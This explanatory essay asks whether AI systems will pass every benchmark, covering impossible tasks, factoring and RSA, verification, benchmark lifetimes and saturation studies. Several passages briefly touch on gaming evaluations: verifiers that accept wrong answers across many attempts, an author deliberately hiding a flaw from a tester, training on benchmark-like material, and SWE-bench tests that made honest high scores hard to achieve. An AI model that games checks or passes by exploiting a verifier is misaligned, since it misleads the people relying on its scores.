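Suppose a system must predict 10,000 flips of a fair coin, submit all its predictions before the first flip, and get at least 5,200 right. Nothing it can observe helps predict the flips, so every method will get 5,000 right on average. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. The chance of reaching it is about 1 in 30,000.

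However, the prediction requires only that some system eventually passes, which could happen by luck. If 30,000 systems guessed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. With a million flips and the same 52% threshold, each system's chance would fall below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, and no realistic number of entries would make a pass likely.

The coin also has to be fair in practice. Real coins land slightly more often on the side that faced up before the toss, and a system that could watch the throw might predict the result even more accurately. A careful tester would use a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay.

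Most forecasting tasks involve events that are only partly predictable. Suppose the best available evidence makes half of the events in a test 90% likely to go one way and leaves the other half at 50%. The best possible forecaster would be right 70% of the time on average, so a threshold of 75% would be out of reach, just as mistakes in an answer key can put 95% out of reach. Nobody knows the highest achievable score for elections or share prices, so if scores stop rising, the systems may lack skill or may already be predicting as well as the evidence allows.

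### Factoring very large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A tester could choose two large primes at random, keep them secret and publish their 617-digit product. The system would then have a year and $10 million to find the primes on ordinary computers. Checking its answer takes one multiplication. The widely used RSA encryption method builds its public keys from such products, so many websites rely on this task being difficult.

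An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Claude helped to coordinate the computing capacity and did not discover a new method. With the best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly in line with

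exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 617-digit number takes about 30 billion times as much work as a 270-digit one. If the smaller job took a month, the larger one would take about 2.5 billion years on the same machines.

Training by trial and error is unlikely to help directly, because the multiplication shows that a guess is wrong but not which of its digits are right.

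Yet factoring large numbers is infeasible only with known methods on existing computers. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly, so a new method could pass the test without contradicting any theorem, whereas a perfect halting program is provably impossible. Shor's algorithm would also factor quickly on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one.

The tester must choose the primes at random because a flaw in how a particular system uses RSA can expose its secrets without giving anyone a general way to factor. Newsroom America reports that AI agents supervised by Google DeepMind researchers found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

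### The cryptography statements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the agencies did not identify the affected systems. The agencies concluded that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

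The NSA also urged agencies that work with national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies supported the call, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, according to the companies, these weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

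None of this establishes that anyone can factor a 617-digit number on ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) recounts that rumours of a fast factoring method circulated in November, but the official statements do not confirm them. As far as the public record shows, nobody has passed the factoring test or proved that it is impossible.

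The statements do weaken the general argument from past failure. People trust most encryption because experts have tried to break it and found no practical shortcut, but researchers at AI companies have now found weaknesses that earlier experts had missed or not published. A forecaster should therefore give this kind of task a low probability of being passed rather than zero.

On 30 November Anthropic published its other cryptographic result, a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of post-quantum methods. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the method beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is dramatically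 slower at real sizes. A benchmark with realistic keys would therefore be no closer to being passed. According to thezvi, these papers are also separate from the discoveries behind the government's warning.

### Open problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, consists of 68 open mathematics problems. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (2.9%) within the fixed budget and reportedly five (7.4%) across all attempts.

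When a benchmark uses open problems, its makers cannot be sure that every problem has a solution of the form they ask for. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve every equation of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there isn't one. The task was impossible even though it was precisely defined and anyone could have checked a proposed answer.

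Accepting either a proof or a disproof avoids only part of this difficulty. Abel's result would then have counted as a solution, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, cannot prove or disprove some statements. For those, the rules would also have to accept a proof that the stated axioms cannot settle the question, and even that proof may not exist.

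A few problems with no acceptable solution can make a high threshold impossible to reach. To score 90% on a set of 68 problems, a system has to solve 62. If seven had no acceptable solution, it could solve at most 61. Astra's result doesn't show whether the Erdős set contains any such problems, because a system could fail repeatedly on a problem that is solvable but very hard.

### Opponents who also use AI

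Some tasks are precisely defined but require beating opponents who keep improving. Suppose an investment system must earn more in a year than 90% of professional funds. A fund whose system was much better than its rivals' might do this. If every fund then bought that system, at most a tenth of them could beat the other 90%, and further progress in AI would not raise that share.

Two goals can also conflict. One might require a detector to catch 90% of the essays by the newest text generator, and the other might require a generator to get half its essays past the newest detector. The two cannot succeed against each other at the same time, although each might succeed for a while after an upgrade.

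Encryption also changes in response to attacks. CBS News reports that the NSA advised agencies to upgrade the systems they could fix immediately and to isolate and monitor the rest. A bet that AI will break "the encryption that banks use" would therefore refer to different methods in different years.

Naming the opponent mostly solves this problem. "Beat version 8 of Stockfish on specified hardware" is a fixed task, and a pass still counts after a stronger version appears. But the result becomes less informative as the opponent ages. A criterion that requires a current opponent should at least include the date on which the opponent must be current.

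### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's law assumes that many tasks are easier to check than to do, and critics have cited the halting problem against this assumption. Writing a program that halts is easy, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Defenders reply that this compares producing one solution with judging every possible submission. A tester who wants a program that halts can reject an unclear program and ask for a simpler one, or require a proof that it halts. Critics answer that these measures work less well against an author who is trying to deceive the tester. The author needs to hide only one flaw, so a tester who wants to confirm that software is secure must rule out flaws for every possible input.

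The defenders correctly answer that other experts or AI systems can search for the flaw, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But this only helps to establish that a flaw exists. After ten repairs, the tester still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh flaw. And if a flaw fools everyone, nobody records it, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

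People who write benchmarks can keep checking easy by requiring the system to prove its answer. Without a proof, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. For example, a computer can quickly produce a 617-digit number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to confirm that a number from someone else has this property, unless that person also supplies the primes.

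A verifier that accepts wrong answers makes a benchmark easier to pass. Suppose it accepts one wrong solution in 1,000 and a system may submit 5,000 independent attempts. Even if the system cannot do the task, it has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one accepted. If one in a million of its attempts is right, about 99.9% of the accepted solutions will be wrong. An accepted wrong solution still counts as a pass under the written scoring rule, so the prediction comes true for that benchmark even though the system hasn't done the task.

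If checking a solution takes too much work, a correct one may never receive a score. Newsroom America says an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Tom's Hardware lists the claimed proof among several AI-assisted proofs that nobody has verified, and expects checking them to take enormous work. Writing proofs in a formal language reduces this work because a computer can check each step, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

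Some checks take too long, however much money is spent on them. "Design a container that will hold nuclear waste for 10,000 years without leaking" is a precise task, but a direct test would take 10,000 years. Engineers can heat and corrode a sample to imitate ageing, and a system could pass that test much sooner, but that test is a different benchmark.

### Saving the prediction from circularity

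Wei's claim covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which excludes many of these examples but also lets a defender call any other unsolved task impossible. If "possible" only means that some system will eventually succeed, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict which benchmarks systems will pass.

To avoid this, a defender needs evidence of impossibility that doesn't come from the systems' failures. The halting proof, Abel's proof and the definition of a fair coin all provide it. Factoring doesn't meet this standard, because the main reason to think it infeasible is that everyone who has tried has failed so far.

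A simpler fix is to count only tasks that some person or team has already done under the same rules. Folding laundry qualifies, so if no robot could do it by a stated deadline, that would count against the prediction. The rule excludes perfect halting decisions, the million-flip test, the 617-digit number and unsolved mathematics problems, without anyone having to decide which of them are possible. It also excludes tasks that are impractical to mark, because someone must have marked the human attempt.

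"Under the same rules" has to cover several things:

- The person must succeed reliably, since one of 30,000 guessers might predict 5,200 coin flips by luck.
- The person must have the same information as the system. Whoever made an RSA key already knows its prime factors.
- The rules must not depend on who is taking the test. People win races that are open only to people, but a machine's exclusion reveals nothing about its speed.

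One-time achievements are harder to use as benchmarks than tasks people repeat with new material, such as translating a fresh document or folding another basket of clothes. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s after years of work, he had to find a proof that did not yet exist. Current models have probably read about his proof, so only a model whose training data ended before his work could attempt the same task.

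It also excludes some of the most impressive successes. AlphaEvolve's new arrangement of hexagons would not count, nor would the Erdős problems that Astra solved if no person had solved them first. Tasks with a threshold above the best human score would be excluded too. The repaired prediction is that machine learning will match what people can already do. This is narrower than Wei's version, but a single qualifying task still unpassed at the deadline would refute it.

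### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The repair makes failure count, but it doesn't prove that machines can do everything people can. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot match human intelligence as a whole. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) sets out their argument and replies to it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level artificial general intelligence is impossible because the human brain is a complex system. They think engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain's cognitive system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They argue that no such model is possible for a complex system.

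Landgrebe and Smith rely on two properties of complex systems. Averages over time and space lose information about these systems, and their behaviour depends on more than the last one or two steps. In conversation, for example, each speaker forms and interprets remarks according to the intentions of the moment. They conclude that we can explain some of what happens in a conversation but cannot build a model that predicts it, and that no body of data could be adequate for training one. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

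Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics is inadequate. They write of "any known type of mathematical model", but to reach their conclusion they would also have to show that no other type could exist. He adds that specialists they cite on complex systems regard such systems as algorithmic, meaning that step-by-step rules can describe them.

He also rejects the demand for exact prediction. People hold conversations without predicting each other's words, and a machine might do the same imperfectly. It also doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the internal process in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers want only simulation.

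This objection is persuasive for conversation tests. GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in most of its short games without any model that could predict exactly what the interrogators would type. This shows that a system can pass a scored conversation test without the kind of model Landgrebe and Smith consider necessary. They could answer that a few minutes of small talk is far from mastering language, and the result doesn't settle whether a system could do that without such a model.

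The same disagreement arises over self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, while Rapaport would ask whether serious accidents become less frequent overall. A benchmark can test only Rapaport's standard, because no finite test could show that a fleet of cars would never crash. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then about 300 million miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate was no higher.

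Rapaport notes that the book argues against general AI, not narrow AI. A system can pass a narrow benchmark with good enough results on a limited task, and systems have passed many without emulating a brain. The book's argument applies directly only where the scoring rule requires near-exact prediction of a complex system, such as guessing a stranger's next hundred words in a conversation. In those cases, as with coin flips, the information available to the system does not determine the answer.

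Landgrebe and Smith's argument bears more on the claim that one system could pass every benchmark. Rapaport describes general AI as a single system that can do most or all narrow tasks in a coordinated way, which is close to that claim. But even if Landgrebe and Smith were right that no such system can exist, different systems could still pass every benchmark between them.

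## How long benchmarks have lasted

Few of the benchmarks that AI developers compete on resemble the halting problem. Systems have passed most of the famous ones, taking anywhere from months to many years.

### Twelve lifetimes

The table uses a 90% threshold for all twelve well-known benchmarks, because lifetimes measured against different thresholds are hard to compare. A system may work through many solutions to a question, as long as it submits no more answers than the benchmark allows. The older figures come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and from developers' announcements. The table gives each lifetime in months from launch to first pass, and a plus sign marks a benchmark that no system had passed when observation ended.

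| Benchmark | Launch | First best score | Human baseline | Reached 90% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge (objects in photographs, five guesses) | May 2010 | 72% | 95% | September 2014 | 52 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (ambiguous pronouns) | March 2011 | 58% (2016) | 92% | November 2019 | 104 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | May 2019 | 71% | 90% | January 2021 | 20 |
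| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | about 64% (average person) | December 2025 | 73 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 44% | 90% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | 39 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | March 2021 | 7% | 40% (one doctoral student), 90% (one Olympiad medallist) | May 2024 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | November 2023 | 39% | 70% (specialists) | November 2025 | 24 |
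| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | August 2024 | 33% | none | not by February 2026, when OpenAI dropped it | 18+ |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | January 2025 | 9% | none | not by December 2026 | 23+ |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | March 2025 | under 5% | 60% (average person) | July 2026 | 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | 5% | none | September 2026, corrected set | 14 |
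| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | March 2026 | 0.4% | 100% (second-best of ten players) | September 2026, developer's harness | 6 |

Some of these passes depend on generous conditions. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU with a method that sampled 32 solutions to each question, but only 83.7% in the usual format. The GPQA date relies on Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists that score among those still awaiting independent checks. No system has yet reached 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

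The human baselines vary in quality too. The ImageNet figure comes mainly from one researcher who trained himself on the categories and then labelled 1,500 photographs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC-AGI-3 uses the second-best of ten first-time players as the standard in each game, so the human baseline is 100% even though an average player would score far lower.

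Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the twelve still in regular use that no system has passed under any conditions. The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41% for its Deep Think version in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives 53.3% for Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, ahead of 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Systems could use tools in the November 2026 tests, so part of the latest rise may come from searching and calculating. Errors in the answer key may also prevent systems from reaching 90%. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

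Journal du Net has no score on the exam for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) instead reports that the model scored 59 points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, one more than Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes GPT-6.2 with newer tests, such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work. Once a benchmark stops separating the leading models, companies have little reason to pay for another run, so published scores often stop before anyone knows how high they could go.

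### ARC-AGI-1: five years of little progress

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in November 2019. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations on grids. By the end of 2023 the best score was 33%. Language models did much worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize. The best scores on MMLU roughly doubled over the same period.

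In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes. Within six months the best score on the private tasks had risen to 55.5%. The strongest entries used fairly small models and trained them further on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. Much of this was possible earlier, so progress had probably been slow partly because few people were working on the problem.

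On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The second score beat the prize organisers' 85% target five years and one month after the benchmark's launch. o3 didn't win the prize, which required an open-source system that could run offline within a small computing budget. OpenAI had included public ARC tasks in the model's training data, which the rules allow.

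The benchmark's lifetime therefore depends on which of these results counts as a pass. It lasted 61 months if the threshold is 85% with no limit on spending, and 73 months if the threshold is 90%, which no verified score reached until GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in December 2025. That run cost about $12 a task, compared with an estimated $4,500 for the best o3 run. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% by July 2026.

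### FrontierMath Tier 4: fourteen months

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In Epoch's tests the record rose to 19% in November with Gemini 3 Pro, 31% in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

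The score rose from 38% to 97.6% in six months, but Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in between. If the original answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the first version, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three fifths of the maximum possible score.

Models' first scores on Tier 4 were lower than on ARC-AGI-1, and Tier 4 requires knowledge that very few people have, yet it lasted about a fifth as long. Difficulty for people was a poor guide to how long either benchmark would last. Several other differences could explain the gap, though two cases are too few to show which mattered most. When Tier 4 appeared, developers were already training reasoning models on millions of mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they competed publicly over mathematics scores. Such training didn't exist for most of the time that ARC-AGI-1 lasted, and few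 large laboratories reported results on it until 2024.

### A survival estimate

Systems have passed ten of the twelve benchmarks at 90%, and the median lifetime of those ten is 31 months. Leaving out the other two biases this figure downwards, because a benchmark that has gone unpassed for 23 months is evidence of durability even though its final lifetime is unknown.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps every case in the count for as long as anyone observed it. At each time *t*ᵢ when a pass occurs, let *n*ᵢ be the number of benchmarks still under observation and unpassed just before it, and *d*ᵢ the number passed at that moment. The estimated share that survives beyond time *t* is

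*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all passes up to *t*.

Systems passed ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 at 6, 14 and 16 months, which left 9 of 12 benchmarks, or 75%, unpassed. SWE-bench Verified was still unpassed when its observation ended at 18 months, so eight benchmarks remained when SuperGLUE was passed at 20 months. The estimated share still unpassed then falls to 0.75 × 7/8 = 66%. Observation of Humanity's Last Exam ended at 23 months, also without a pass, which left six. The share falls to 55% with GPQA Diamond, passed at 24 months, and to 44% with MATH, passed at 38 months. The estimated median lifetime is therefore 38 months, seven months longer than the median that ignores the unpassed benchmarks.

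Twelve cases support only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of benchmarks still unpassed after two years runs from about 25% to 85%.

Models have passed recent benchmarks sooner after launch than older ones. The six benchmarks launched by March 2021 lasted a median of about 46 months. Among the six launched since November 2023, the share not yet passed reaches one half at 16 months, or drops below one half at 24 months if ARC-AGI-3 counts as unpassed. Better models and far more spending could explain the change, but easier questions can't, because the newer tests were mostly harder for people.

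Lowering the threshold shortens the lifetimes further. Nine of the benchmarks started below 50%. Systems reached 50% within about 4 months on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, 6 on ARC-AGI-3, 9 on ARC-AGI-2, 14 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 15 on MMLU and MATH, 17 on Humanity's Last Exam and 60 on ARC-AGI-1. Some of these figures are upper limits because the exact month is unclear, so the median lifetime at 50% is at most 14 months. At 90%, the median for the same nine is 24 months. It rises to 38 if the ARC-AGI-3 score has to come from the Standard harness, because one disputed pass can move the median of such a small group by more than a year.

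How long a benchmark lasted also depends on which human baseline is used. On MATH, Google's Minerva took 15 months from the benchmark's release to beat a doctoral student's score of 40%, but models took 38 months to match an Olympiad medallist's 90%. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 passed specialists' score of 70% after 10 months, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 90% after 24 months.

### What larger studies find

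Twelve famous benchmarks are a tiny part of the total. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates.

They then grouped the series of record scores by the shape of their progress, using only series with at least five entries over a year or more. Of 1,079 series, 460 (43%) grew fairly continuously, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed flat for a while before a late burst. FrontierMath Tier 4 resembles the first group and ARC-AGI-1 the third, so the slow history of ARC-AGI-1 isn't very unusual.

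The 35% that levelled off don't all count as solved. As Ott and colleagues point out, a score can stop rising because systems have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest. The shape of the curve alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, covers fewer benchmarks but examines them more closely. It defines a benchmark as saturated when evaluators can no longer reliably separate the top models and scores are close to the highest level observed. For each of 60 text benchmarks, the researchers compared the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best score *s*₅:

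SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

Here *n* is the number of test questions and SE estimates the random error in the gap between the two scores. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with that error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

Systems had not necessarily passed these 29 benchmarks. If five models all scored between 30% and 31% on a 100-question test, the index would be above 0.99. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls such cases stagnation and reports that its data often cannot distinguish them from true saturation.

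The count also depends on a choice in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by the number of questions, *n*, but the researchers divided by its square root to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. For example, if a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.78 with the square root, which counts as highly saturated, but practically zero with *n*. When the researchers divided by *n* instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore a much stronger finding than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

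The study also looked for design features that delay saturation:

| Feature | Result | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five | Consistent direction, but the simple trend is not statistically significant |
| Larger test set | Less saturation | Partly built into the formula, which assumes less random error in larger tests |
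| Expert-written questions | Less saturation than crowdsourced questions at similar ages | Age differences between the groups make it hard to isolate the cause |
| Private test set | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | Groups of similar size and age |
| Several languages | Less saturation at first sight | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

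Having experts write the benchmark looks like the most promising way to delay saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* lists ARC-AGI, one of the main examples, among the expert-designed benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated, but by July 2026 systems had reached at least 90% on its first two versions. Larger tests let evaluators distinguish a 92% model from a 90% model for longer, but they don't delay the first 90% score.

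### What the record leaves out

Researchers remember benchmarks that attracted competition, and competition helps get benchmarks solved. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. A list made from memory will come almost entirely from the popular group, as the twelve benchmarks here do. Their median lifetime is therefore a poor guide to how long a test will last if few research groups try it.

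*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no significant link between citations and saturation after allowing for age, which seems to suggest the opposite. But most of the benchmarks it studied were highly cited or appeared in at least five developers' reports, so its result can't show what happens to obscure ones.

Researchers also abandon some benchmarks before they are solved. The survival estimate handles these benchmarks correctly only if the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how long they would have lasted. SWE-bench Verified may violate this assumption, because OpenAI withdrew it partly over faulty tests that made high scores hard to achieve honestly. The bias could be large across the field, because nearly half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the 2022 study have too few results to tell whether scores were rising.

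Designers also influence how long a benchmark lasts. A test is useless for comparing models if they all pass it already or will all score zero on it for 20 years. Designers therefore aim just beyond current ability, and the record mostly measures how far beyond it they managed to aim. Humanity's Last Exam went further and excluded questions that leading models could answer. This lowers the first score, but the models narrowly missed some of the remaining questions, and a slightly better model may get those right. A very low first score has done little to make a benchmark last. ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.4% and lasted 6 months, while ImageNet started at 72% and lasted 52 months.

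Developers may also shorten benchmarks' lifetimes by training models on similar material, which keeping the tests secret cannot prevent. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model scored 30.2% on that benchmark, nearly four times the previous record, but made a much smaller gain over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 could explain the difference, but the two sets of games may instead require different skills.

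The record is good evidence that systems pass most prominent benchmarks that people work on, but much weaker evidence that they will pass every benchmark. Even if systems had passed all twelve, and the twelve were a random sample, up to 22% of similar benchmarks could still be impossible to pass, at 95% confidence. If 22% were impossible, a random sample of twelve would include none of them about one time in 20. These twelve are not a random sample, and all of them take place on a screen, so they provide no evidence about physical tasks such as folding laundry.

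### Predicting a pass from the score curve

If scores rise smoothly, a forecaster should be able to extend the curve to predict when they will reach the threshold. The commentator Alberto did this informally for ARC-AGI-3 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026). GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% about three months later. He wrote that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued.

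The answer depends on the line. Through those two scores, a forecaster could draw at least three curves:

| Curve | What continues | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The score multiplies by 18 every three months | Late September 2026 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | The odds of success grow at a constant rate | Late November 2026 |
| Straight line | The score gains 2.5 points a month | Spring 2029 |

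GPT-6 Astra passed in the developer's harness on 3 September, earlier than all three dates. In the Standard harness it scored 62.7%, while the logistic curve would have predicted roughly 38% by then. The scores that the curves extrapolated are also calculated in an unusual way. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the system needs and squares the result, up to a maximum of 100%. A moderate gain in efficiency can therefore raise the score a lot. For example, a system that needs three times as many actions as a person to finish a level scores 11%, and its score rises to 100% if it matches the person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, which is well beyond the efficiency needed for the maximum score.

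Logistic extrapolation worked tolerably for FrontierMath Tier 4, where one method kept improving, but failed badly for ARC-AGI-1, where a new method arrived. On Tier 4, a curve through 5% in July 2025 and 38% in March 2026 would have put 90% in about December 2026, three months later than it happened, although Epoch changed the problems in between. On ARC-AGI-1, a curve through 20% in 2020 and 33% at the end of 2023 would have put the 85% target in the second half of the 2030s, but o3 reached it at the end of 2024.

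Fitting curves to more data still doesn't reliably show where progress will stop. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to the best scores on five benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, an S-shaped curve fitted best, with an estimated ceiling of 92%, but Google and OpenAI had already reported higher scores of 93.8% and 93.2% in December 2025. For the programming test HumanEval, the estimated ceiling was 104%, which no system can score. On MATH, a straight line fitted better than both S-shaped curves, though it must eventually cross 100%. Each fit used only 7 to 10 record scores, and the S-shaped curves have four adjustable values, so the data could hardly determine a ceiling.

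Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examines how large the next record is likely to be. It begins with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because the sport has long, detailed lists of records. In 25 categories, improvements shrank according to a power law as the number of previous records grew. With an exponent of −1, for example, the tenth improvement would be a tenth the size of the first. Combining this pattern with a simple model of when new records occur predicted future speedrunning records better than assuming no improvement.

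There was much less evidence for machine learning, where even the longest-running benchmarks had only about a dozen improvements. The model beat a simple baseline, but Epoch AI found no definitive evidence that a power law applied. If one does, about one improvement in fifty would be more than ten times as large as recent ones. The chance of at least one such leap in a dozen independent improvements would be 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. A forecaster following 12 benchmarks with a dozen improvements each should then expect about three leaps, without knowing where they will come. The study helps estimate the risk of a surprise, but it doesn't predict when a system will pass a benchmark.

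The power law is also a poor fit for early record scores on ARC-AGI-3, which rose from 0.43% to 1.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, with each gain larger than the last. A power law with shrinking improvements may describe progress on a mature benchmark better than on one where systems have only just begun to succeed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) argues that single benchmarks saturate quickly because each covers a narrow range of difficulty, and puts many of them on a common scale of capability. That scale can still measure progress after one test runs out of hard questions. Extending the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The method can also forecast progress on a benchmark with few results, if someone can place its difficulty on the scale. But the extrapolation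 does not account for what drives the trend, and the paper warns that the trend could slow down or speed up.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how much forecasts depend on that assumption. It models progress as separate contributions from basic language models and reasoning, and finds that S-shaped growth fits past results better than exponential growth. That fit doesn't establish that progress will level off, and the paper acknowledges that its model has more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential trend. According to the paper, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. ARC-AGI-1 scores from before December 2024 gave no sign that the reasoning breakthrough was coming.

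## What decides which milestones come first

The histories of ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath Tier 4 suggest that how hard tasks are for people is a poor guide to the order in which machines master them. Forecasters have proposed seven other factors: how quickly and cheaply someone can check an attempt, how long the task takes, how much relevant data exists, whether the work is digital or physical, how much judgment the instructions leave to the system, how much success depends on other people, and how reliable the system must be. Researchers have measured the effect of task length most thoroughly.

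### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and a three-step method for measuring it:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
3. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

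The curve is logistic, so the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

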